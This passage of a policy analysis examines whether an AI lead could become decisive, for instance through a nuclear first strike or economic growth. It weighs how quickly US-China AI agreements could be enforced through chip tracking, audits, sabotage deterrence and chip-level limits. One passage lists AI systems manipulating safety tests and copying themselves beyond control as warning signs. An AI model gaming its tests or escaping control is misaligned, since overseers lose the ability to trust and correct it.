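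**New weapons.** Delaney mentions tiny drones that could block missile launchers with small explosions, but expects such an attack to leave dozens of warheads usable. Missile defense might stop the rest. Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the United States has only 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of success. If each targeted a different warhead, they would stop about 24. Pimpale argues that AI could make weapons so much cheaper to design and produce that a superpower could afford thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in space.

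**Economic outgrowth.** The leader might also grow so rich that others could not compete. Suppose two equal economies start doubling every year, one of them six months before the other. The first stays 41 percent larger, a big advantage but far from domination. If the second never starts doubling, the first is eight times as large after three years.

Winter-Levy's example of Russia suggests that even this may not be enough. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has limited power over Moscow because Russia can threaten nuclear escalation when its vital interests are at stake. An economy that doubled every year would need almost four years to become 15 times the size of an initially equal rival, even if the rival didn't grow at all.

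A lead in AI models may also matter less than it seems to if the leader is slow to use them. The blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models one or two years behind America's but putting them into robots, drones and missile systems sooner. Military power would then depend on how many machines each side had equipped with AI as well as on whose model was smarter.

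### The case that a first strike could work

Pimpale's argument for a disarming strike assumes a surprise attack in peacetime. Most of the target's missiles would be in known silos, most of its mobile launchers in their garrisons, and only a few of its submarines at sea. Missiles launched from the attacker's submarines near the coast could arrive in less than ten minutes, while the target's leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a response. The attacker's interceptors would then have to stop any surviving missiles the target launched.

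On this view, the defender's countermeasures would help, but the attacker could use its better AI to overcome them faster than the defender could invent new ones. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI could achieve all this in two to five years. The analysis considers whether a strike would be technically feasible, not whether a government would order one.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree that much depends on whether AI improves faster than the defender adapts. They expect the defender to do better, since it can take cheap measures such as moving its launchers more often and needs only a few weapons to survive. Even a very advanced AI would have to obey the laws of physics, and armed forces take a long time to test new equipment and rewrite their plans.

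The leading country would also have reason to doubt its own advantage. Lalwani imagines telling the president that an AI can locate every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to believe the AI and risk American cities on a plan nobody could test in advance. If a strike destroyed 95 percent of 600 warheads, 30 would remain. The same uncertainty could reassure a rival, though a government that feared the worst might still attack before the leading country was ready.

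A country with survivable nuclear weapons, such as missiles on submarines at sea, can probably deter an invasion, because its threat to retaliate is believable when its survival is at stake. A threat to start a nuclear war over a forbidden training run is much less believable, so the country leading in AI might get away with breaking an AI agreement, particularly if it made its own chips and did not depend on its rivals for anything else.

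### When a sanction would come too late

Growth can be fast or slow and a lead decisive or not, which gives four combinations:

| | Lead becomes decisive | Lead does not become decisive |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast growth** | AI suddenly finds hidden weapons or disables command networks, and sanctions probably come too late | The leader has far better AI, but rivals can still retaliate, impose costs or catch up |
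| **Slow growth** | The leader builds sensors and interceptors for years, and sanctions can work if others act in time | Rivals copy the leader's advances, and even slow sanctions can restore the balance |

The faster an AI lead grows, the more likely it is to become decisive before sanctions take effect. Slower growth would give governments more time to respond, but they could waste it, as they did when Germany rearmed in the 1930s.

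The need to build hardware can lengthen the response window even if software improves very quickly. Suppose a country breaks an agreement and needs 12 months to develop superhuman AI, while the enforcement delay is 18 months. If the AI could disable the other side's nuclear forces immediately, the sanction would arrive six months too late. If the country instead had to spend another 24 months building satellites and interceptors, its advantage would take 36 months to become decisive, and the sanction would arrive 18 months before that.

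Inspectors would also get a second chance to detect the breach. If they missed the secret software project but noticed the construction when it began in month 12, a sanction that took a year to work would still take effect in month 24. Winter-Levy similarly distinguishes a breakthrough in intelligence analysis, which rivals might never notice, from covering the ocean with sensors, which they could see and respond to.

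This extra time could shrink. If automated factories cut construction from 24 months to nine, the leader would finish in month 21, before the later sanction took effect. Lifland thinks AI could substantially speed up hardware production within about a year of automating coding. The leader might also disguise what it was building. Pimpale suggests that orbital weapons could look like data centers in space, so rivals might see the launches without recognizing the danger.

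A six-month lead is short compared with two years of construction. A follower that kept pace would have superhuman AI in month 18 and could spend the remaining 18 months designing countermeasures. But the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* warns that even a narrow victory could leave a few people in control of the world's only superintelligent AIs "for some months". They could use those months to sabotage the follower's AI program. Delaney likewise describes a leader that first interferes with its rivals' AI development, then builds up its economy and armed forces. If the sabotage worked, a lead of months could grow to years, giving the leader time to build the hardware.

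Other countries may be most likely to intervene if AI takeoff happens at an intermediate speed. Delaney argues that a very fast takeoff could surprise China, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive advantage. A takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China both a reason to act and time to do so. Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, though China could be wrong about this.

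### How much of this is judgment

Forecasts of takeoff speed look more precise than the evidence justifies. The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of its model's settings and that the rest are intuitive guesses. In December 2025, improvements to the model pushed back its forecast for full coding automation by three to five years, more than any new evidence had. Kokotajlo trusts the model's forecasts of takeoff speed less than its forecasts of when takeoff will begin.

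METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) shows how sensitive such models can be to a single setting. In the 2025 version, changing one setting could move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That setting controls whether each doubling of the length of tasks AIs can complete is easier than the last. METR's alternative has eight settings instead of 33 and predicts that AI will do 99 percent of AI research by around 2032. A simpler model is easier to check, but it can leave out something important.

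Partly in response to this problem, the AI Futures Project now also makes forecasts from programmers' productivity and from company revenue. Kokotajlo found it reassuring that all three methods gave nearly the same date. But the same people chose the inputs for each method, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

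People close to the technology disagree about what is already happening. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer of 2026. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, accept that there is evidence of rapid progress toward automating AI research, but say it is less clear how much this will speed up AI progress overall. Both could be right if experiments are a severe bottleneck.

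Forecasts of a decisive advantage rest on even less data. Pimpale calls the analysis of a first strike qualitative because much of the information needed for a numerical estimate is classified. Winter-Levy and Lalwani can cite decades in which submarines stayed hidden, but nobody was using superhuman AI to search for them. Winter-Levy acknowledges that AI might invent a way to find submarines that nobody can anticipate.

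## Assessments of how fast AI agreements could be enforced

Forecasts of takeoff suggest how much time an enforcer might have to respond to a breach. No one has measured how long a response would take, because no government has yet enforced an agreement to limit AI development. The best available figures come from proposals, a few tools that companies are starting to use, and nuclear agreements.

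### The terms of Plan A

The most detailed proposal is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*. In that scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. They publish all AI research so that each can see what the other is working on, and each deliberately leaves its data centers vulnerable to destruction by the other.

*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) briefly summarizes a plan under which inspectors would track 98.5 percent of AI chips, mainly at audited sites. The technology for checking what those chips do would take one to two years to develop. The plan assumes it will take about ten years before anyone can build computing power that inspectors cannot track.

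Suppose one country hides all of the missing 1.5 percent of the world's chips, and the leading AI project had 15 percent when the deal began. The secret project then has a tenth of the leader's original compute. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as in Gan's simulation, a takeoff that would have taken the leader 18 months takes the secret project almost five years. But if the world's stock of chips grows tenfold and 1.5 percent is still hidden, the secret project needs only 18 months. At the fastest growth the plan allows, a doubling every year, the stock grows tenfold in a little over three years. Tracking a fixed percentage of chips therefore gives less protection as a pause goes on and the stock grows.

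The plan's designers acknowledge in *Additional research for Plan A* that they disagreed about covert projects while writing it and remain substantially uncertain. The blogger Dave Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan needs declarations covering about 99 percent of the world's AI compute, although many of the systems for checking those declarations do not exist yet.

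Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a stricter agreement that would restrict dangerous AI research as well as large training runs. Restricting research would close a loophole, since better algorithms can substitute for chips. It would also make inspection harder, because a few researchers are much harder to find than a data center.

### Detecting a breach

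*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides verification into three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Oversight seems to include audits and inspections, proof to include cryptographic evidence of what a chip has computed, and infrastructure to include monitoring or limits built into the equipment. The methods vary in maturity, and Shih and colleagues want more testing before the two countries settle on any of them.

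**Chip declarations.** Each country would list its AI chips and their locations, and inspectors would look for chips that were missing or in the wrong place. An Nvidia tool that already covers 100,000 chips could help. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the company plans location checks for firms outside the United States that rent out its chips, but has given no start date. The checks can place a chip to within about 20 miles at best, which is precise enough to detect a chip leaving the country, but not one moving to an undeclared building across town.

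**Satellites and public records.** Large data centers are hard to hide during construction. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how the research group Epoch AI maps American sites using satellite images, building permits and other local documents. A government with spy satellites could presumably do better, although it might not have access to building permits in a rival country. There is no tested figure for how soon it would find a site that someone was trying to hide. A satellite image of a known data center also does not show whether its chips are serving customers or training a forbidden model.

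**Inspection of declared data centers.** The fastest proposed inspections would detect a breach in about two weeks. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that companies log every job their chips run, including who started it and what code and data it used. People and AI systems would sort the jobs by whether they could make AI more capable. Every two weeks, the company would publish the totals, and an outside auditor would check them. In one of their examples, pacing cuts the share of compute spent on improving capabilities from 66 to 20 percent.

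Dean and Larsen say that the basic version would not hold up in a real slowdown, when companies would have much to gain from cheating. With extra measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reported 20 percent could really be using 26 percent, which is 30 percent more than it reported. Under Gan's square-root rule, its research would be about 14 percent faster than its rivals thought. An advantage of that size would take years to become a long lead, so errors inside declared sites are a smaller concern for an enforcer than a large undeclared site.

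Each disclosure would also describe perhaps 30 projects the company had classified as harmless, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they use. A disguised project using 1 percent of that compute would have a 26 percent chance of appearing in any one disclosure and a 70 percent chance of appearing at least once in two months, but someone would still have to recognize it from the description.

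**Intelligence.** In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect national intelligence agencies to search for hidden chips and report them to an international body, as they do with nuclear programs. Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, thinks American AI projects are probably too poorly protected to keep their technical progress secret from China. But fewer influential people in China than in the United States seem to believe that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so the Chinese government could have accurate reports and still underestimate their importance.

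A whistleblower can reveal a program that satellites and audits have missed. Vladimir Pasechnik revealed the Soviet biological weapons program by defecting, but only after 14 years. Employees of American AI companies speak out. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman 2026) mentions Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the race toward self-improving AI. Exposing a state's secret project would be far more dangerous than speaking out about a company.

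Automation could also leave fewer people able to expose a secret project. Suppose 200 people know about a project and each has a 0.5 percent chance per year of exposing it. The average wait before someone does is one year. If AIs do most of the work and only 20 people know, the average wait is ten years.

### Why compute thresholds age

Many proposals rely on monitoring training compute, because a huge training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity for weeks or months. Inspectors could notice such a run before it finished. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare any run above a set size in advance and let the other monitor it.

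Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders typically overestimated the compute used to train them.

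Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, that a secret site has 10,000 chips doing 400 trillion useful operations a second each, and that algorithms become six times as efficient every year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025. The table shows how long the site would need to train an equally capable model:

| Year in which training starts | Operations needed | Training time |
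|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 289 days |
| One year later | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 48 days |
| Two years later | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 8 days |

Inspectors visiting monthly would have about nine chances to interrupt the first run, one or two to interrupt the second, and perhaps none to interrupt the third. A declaration threshold of 10²⁶ operations would also not cover the second and third runs. To catch the same capability after two years, the parties would have to divide the threshold by 36, which would bring many more harmless projects under inspection.

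Daley adds that a model can gain abilities without a new training run, for example by spending longer on each problem. A defector could also divide a run among several companies or countries so that no single part crossed the threshold.

Counting all of a project's compute partly solves the problem. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and the experiments that lead to better algorithms also need chips. An audit of total research compute, like the one Dean and Larsen propose, would cover those experiments, whereas a threshold for single training runs would not. But the audit is only useful if nobody has many uncounted chips.

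### From a discrepancy to a decision

Nobody has tested how long attribution would take under an AI agreement. The hardest cases would probably involve permitted and forbidden work on the same chips. To tell them apart, an inspector may need to see network traffic, code and chip usage, which could also reveal a laboratory's methods or its military work. Daley warns that this can lead to a vicious circle in which a government limits access because it fears spying, the limits leave doubts about compliance, and its rival demands more access to settle them.

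Better analysis does not necessarily resolve the conflict between inspection and secrecy, because AI that can find violations in a stream of data can also find secrets in it. Daley proposes channels that reveal only whether a party is complying and let that party check what the inspectors have collected. Researchers have tried methods for limiting leaks of secrets on six narrow tasks, but not against a determined government.

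How much evidence a government demands is also a political choice. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspections.

Wagman's proposal would speed up the decision by having the two countries make part of it in advance. They would agree on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in how much AI research AIs do on their own, more skillful attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in chip use. When enough of these signs appeared, specified kinds of development would slow or stop. This would help because the governments could argue about the definitions before either had an advantage to protect. They could still disagree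 about whether a sign had appeared, especially one as vague as more skillful manipulation.

The table combines the best figures for the steps before a sanction. The figures for attribution and decision come from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran because none exist for AI.

| Step | Best available time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Detection at a declared site | About 14 days, plus the audit | Dean and Larsen's proposed schedule |
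| Detection at a secret site | None | – |
| Attribution | 24 days | Iran's deadline for admitting inspectors to a disputed site |
| Decision | 65 days | About 35 days of talks, then 30 at the Security Council |

For a declared site, these steps add up to 103 days if the audit takes no extra time. That would leave almost nine months for a sanction to work at the start of Gan's simulated pause, but only about two and a half months two years into it. This total is optimistic, since the Europeans waited six years before using the Iran procedure. There is no reliable total for a secret site. Daley's standard for any such system is that finding a forbidden training run after someone has finished and copied the model provides information but does not count as a warning.

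### How fast the sanctions work

The times below for each possible enforcement response are rough judgments, because no country has used any of these responses to punish a breach of an AI agreement.

| Response | When it starts to work | Whether the enforcer can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming its own development | After months | It can pause again, but it keeps what it has learned |
| Cutting off new chips | After months or years | Easily |
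| Cyberattack or covert sabotage | At once, if prepared | No, but the victim may recover in months |
| Missile strikes | At once, if prepared | No |
| Limits built into chips | Possibly within days, if already installed | Easily |

The mildest responses tend to be slow, but enforcers can start them on weaker evidence because a mistake does less harm. Starting earlier can make up for part of the delay. Daley suggests graduated consequences along these lines, beginning with extra inspections and moving on to suspended market access.

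Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to secure a deal that binds both sides. If throttling means restricting China's supply of chips and chipmaking equipment, the threat is more useful for getting an agreement than for stopping a breakout. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats at the start of the pause catches up in 12 months if its compute keeps growing and in about 15 months if its compute stays fixed. A perfect chip embargo that began on the first day of the breakout would therefore delay the follower by only about three months, and one that began after three months of inspections and talks would delay it by less.

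The threat of chip controls would be more effective against a defector that had to build large new data centers before it could win, and if China expected Washington to follow through. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, describes American policy on chip controls as torn between strict enforcement and deal-making with Beijing, and expects a middle course. Any controls traded away for other concessions would no longer be available as a sanction.

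### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a faster sanction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect great powers to attack any rival that seems close to building superintelligence alone, first with cyberattacks on its data centers and then, if necessary, with strikes on the data centers or their power supply. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They think this is already the default and that governments should make it more stable.

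Delaney breaks the first claim into three steps, taking the United States as the leader:

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these estimates gives about 25 percent. The result is sensitive to small changes. Raising each estimate by 10 points gives 39 percent, and lowering each by 10 points gives 15 percent. The estimates are one analyst's judgments, but readers can use them to see which step a critic rejects.

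**Red lines.** A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI research speeds up gradually. If a country increased the size of its training runs by 20 percent a month, no single increase would look like a reason for war, but after a year its runs would be almost nine times as large. Delaney counters that deterrence can work without a precise line. Russian pilots do not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down, but they are more careful than they would be if nobody ever fired. An attacker could also start with small cyberattacks, which would show the other side where the line was and leave time to negotiate. But this takes weeks or months, which a fast takeoff might not allow.

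A country can only sabotage a project that it knows about and can reach. Data centers are currently few, large and fragile. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 assessment that fairly cheap attacks could disable them for months. A government could make its data centers harder to hit by moving them underground or spreading training runs over many sites.

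Delaney lists the opposite measures for anyone who wants sabotage to remain a credible threat. They would build data centers far from cities and deliberately stop short of the highest level of security, so that rivals could see inside and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. Delaney also warns that weak protection lets spies steal the models. Poor security would therefore make the sanction faster but help a follower catch up, and a terrorist group could exploit it too.

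An attack takes effect immediately, but leaders first have to decide to launch it. Delaney thinks governments already accept cyberattacks as normal, while missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI companies are so far outside accepted behavior that China might not rethink its policy in time. Even a successful attack might gain only months. Exploding nuclear weapons high above the United States could damage enough electronics to set AI back years, but China would risk the nuclear war it presumably wanted to avoid.

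MAIM therefore has the shortest response lag of any sanction available today, but the decision to use it is among the least certain. It also does not shorten the detection lag. Delaney concludes that a lasting standoff would depend on good verification, because a country that could not confirm its rival's restraint would be under pressure to cheat first. On that view, the threat of sabotage is more a reason to build an inspection system than a substitute for one.

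### Limits built into chips

A chip that blocks forbidden work would remove most of the response lag, because nobody would have to decide on a sanction after a breach. Aarne and Petrie propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor, which they call a guarantee processor. This second processor could report what the chip had done or stop it from breaking agreed rules. If chips needed a license that expired every 30 days, for example, refusing to renew it would disable them within a month without any attack.

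Both countries would have to trust the hardware. They could design it together and justify every choice, or each could supply its own guarantee processor, with the chip locking whenever the two processors gave different results. Factories would need cameras, resident monitors from each bloc and independent testing.

Aarne and Petrie suggest examining about one finished device in a thousand very closely. Inspectors would have about a 10 percent chance of picking at least one tampered device if there were 100 of them, 63 percent if there were 1,000, and over 99 percent if there were 5,000. The method is therefore good at stopping a secret training run that needs thousands of chips, but poor at stopping a thief who wants to copy a finished model, which may take only one compromised device.

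Aarne and Petrie compare how well two kinds of agreement would last. In a verification-based agreement, the chips provide evidence of what they have done, and governments respond to violations. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips enforce the rules themselves. The test is how much defecting first would raise a country's chance of winning above its chance in an open race. If the gain is small, a country wary of the dangers of a race has little reason to start one.

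A made-up example shows how the two kinds differ. Two equal countries each have a 50 percent chance of winning an open race, and each month of head start adds 3 percentage points to the leader's chance. When one defects, the other takes a month to notice and three more to decide and restart.

- **Verification only:** The defector uses its chips from the first day. Its head start is four months, which adds 12 points.
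- **Rules in the chips:** The defector first spends two months breaking the locks, which the other country notices just as quickly. Its head start is two months, which adds 6 points.
- **Rules that also bind the victim:** The locks take the defector two months to break, but the other country has to wait three extra months for permission to unlock its own chips. The head start is five months, which adds 15 points.

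In the earlier example, where winning was worth 5 and cooperation 3, a head start could add at most 10 points before cooperation failed. Only the second arrangement stays within that limit. Chips that enforce rules therefore give the first defector the least help if a breach quickly frees everyone else from those rules, but they could give it the most if it had a veto over rule changes.

Aarne and Petrie find that comprehensive agreements could be stable under reasonable assumptions, though their analysis reduces countries' choices and the possible outcomes to two each. The more immediate obstacle is the millions of existing chips without these devices, which inspectors would have to register and watch until they wore out or became obsolete. They think a basic system could grow fairly quickly, but a very reliable one would take time.

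Even the less ambitious tools are not ready yet. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, reviews the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification* and concludes that if governments agreed to a training pause now, they would probably have to switch data centers off and use inspectors and satellites to check compliance. That would be expensive, but it would make violations easier to detect. A data center that is supposed to be off should draw almost no power, so inspectors would not need to work out what its chips were computing.

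### Would rivals cheat, and does trust matter?

Some analysts think an agreement with China would fail however quickly it was enforced. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They expect American courts to hold American companies to a treaty while the Communist Party makes sure Chinese companies ignore it. They also argue that because China is behind, slowing everyone else down would help it even before it cheated.

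They also consider verification nearly impossible, because the same model can draft both a legal document and a phishing campaign, and an inspector has nothing to count. According to their note, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument from a conversation with one of them, though that doesn't affect whether the argument is right.

The argument is strong against rules about how people use AI, but weaker against limits on developing it. Dodge and Hochberg say inspections cannot cover chip use, but Dean and Larsen describe in detail how auditors could check it at a cooperative company. Dodge and Hochberg's doubts about hidden chips and stolen models are harder to answer. Differences between the American and Chinese legal systems could also give the two countries different detection lags. An American violation might leak through an employee, a lawsuit or a journalist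 within months, while a Chinese one might not.

Because China is behind in AI, it would gain if only the United States paused, but it would also have more to fear from an open race. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that people who expect China to win if America slows down misjudge China's capabilities. If Vagle is right, an American government could tolerate a longer enforcement delay than it thinks.

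Wagman, who used to lead Israel's authority against money laundering, accepts that the US and China will not trust each other but thinks they do not need to. Neither would benefit from losing control of an AI that can copy itself or help someone make a biological weapon. An agreement limited to such dangers would only have to make cheating detectable and leave the cheater worse off than if it had complied. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, likewise argues that verification technology would let both countries pace AI development without naive trust.

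Friedman replies that a supposedly trustless system still requires a lot of trust. Each country would have to believe the other's initial declaration of its chips and trust the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. Monitoring also cannot give a country a reason to stay in an agreement after its leadership or the balance of power has changed.

The two sides partly address different questions. A government does not have to trust its rival's intentions if it trusts its own ability to detect what the rival is doing and respond in time. This works even against a rival that will cheat whenever it stands to gain, but nobody can yet show that a government would respond to a secret AI project in time. Dodge and Hochberg's pessimism is therefore more persuasive as a warning about an agreement signed today than as proof that no agreement could work.

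### Where talks between the United States and China stand

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not announced any limits on developing it. An earlier attempt at talks stalled after a meeting in Geneva in 2024. In May 2026, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing, China announced a new government dialogue on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Washington had not issued a matching statement.

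Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) predicted in *AI Safety* that the next summit, in Washington in September, would produce little agreement. After the summit, the United States did announce a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). An incident channel could make attribution slightly faster, because a government that noticed something suspicious would know whom to ask.

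Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump mentioned agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no written statement of this. As of early December, no public text defines a breach, allows inspections or sets a penalty.

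Analysts disagree about what the US-China dialogue should attempt. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend a modest exchange of technical practices, with delegations that include both senior officials and experts, and no negotiation over export controls. They think arms control would be too ambitious for the dialogue. The think tank IFP wants the two governments to also use the dialogue to prepare verification measures. It cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research.

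Technical work can start before governments agree on a treaty. Daley's example is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. Its methods later became part of the 1996 test ban treaty. Daley thinks an equivalent for AI would have to work in short cycles and revise its methods as the technology changed, perhaps starting with separate national exercises that measured how quickly each method gave a warning.
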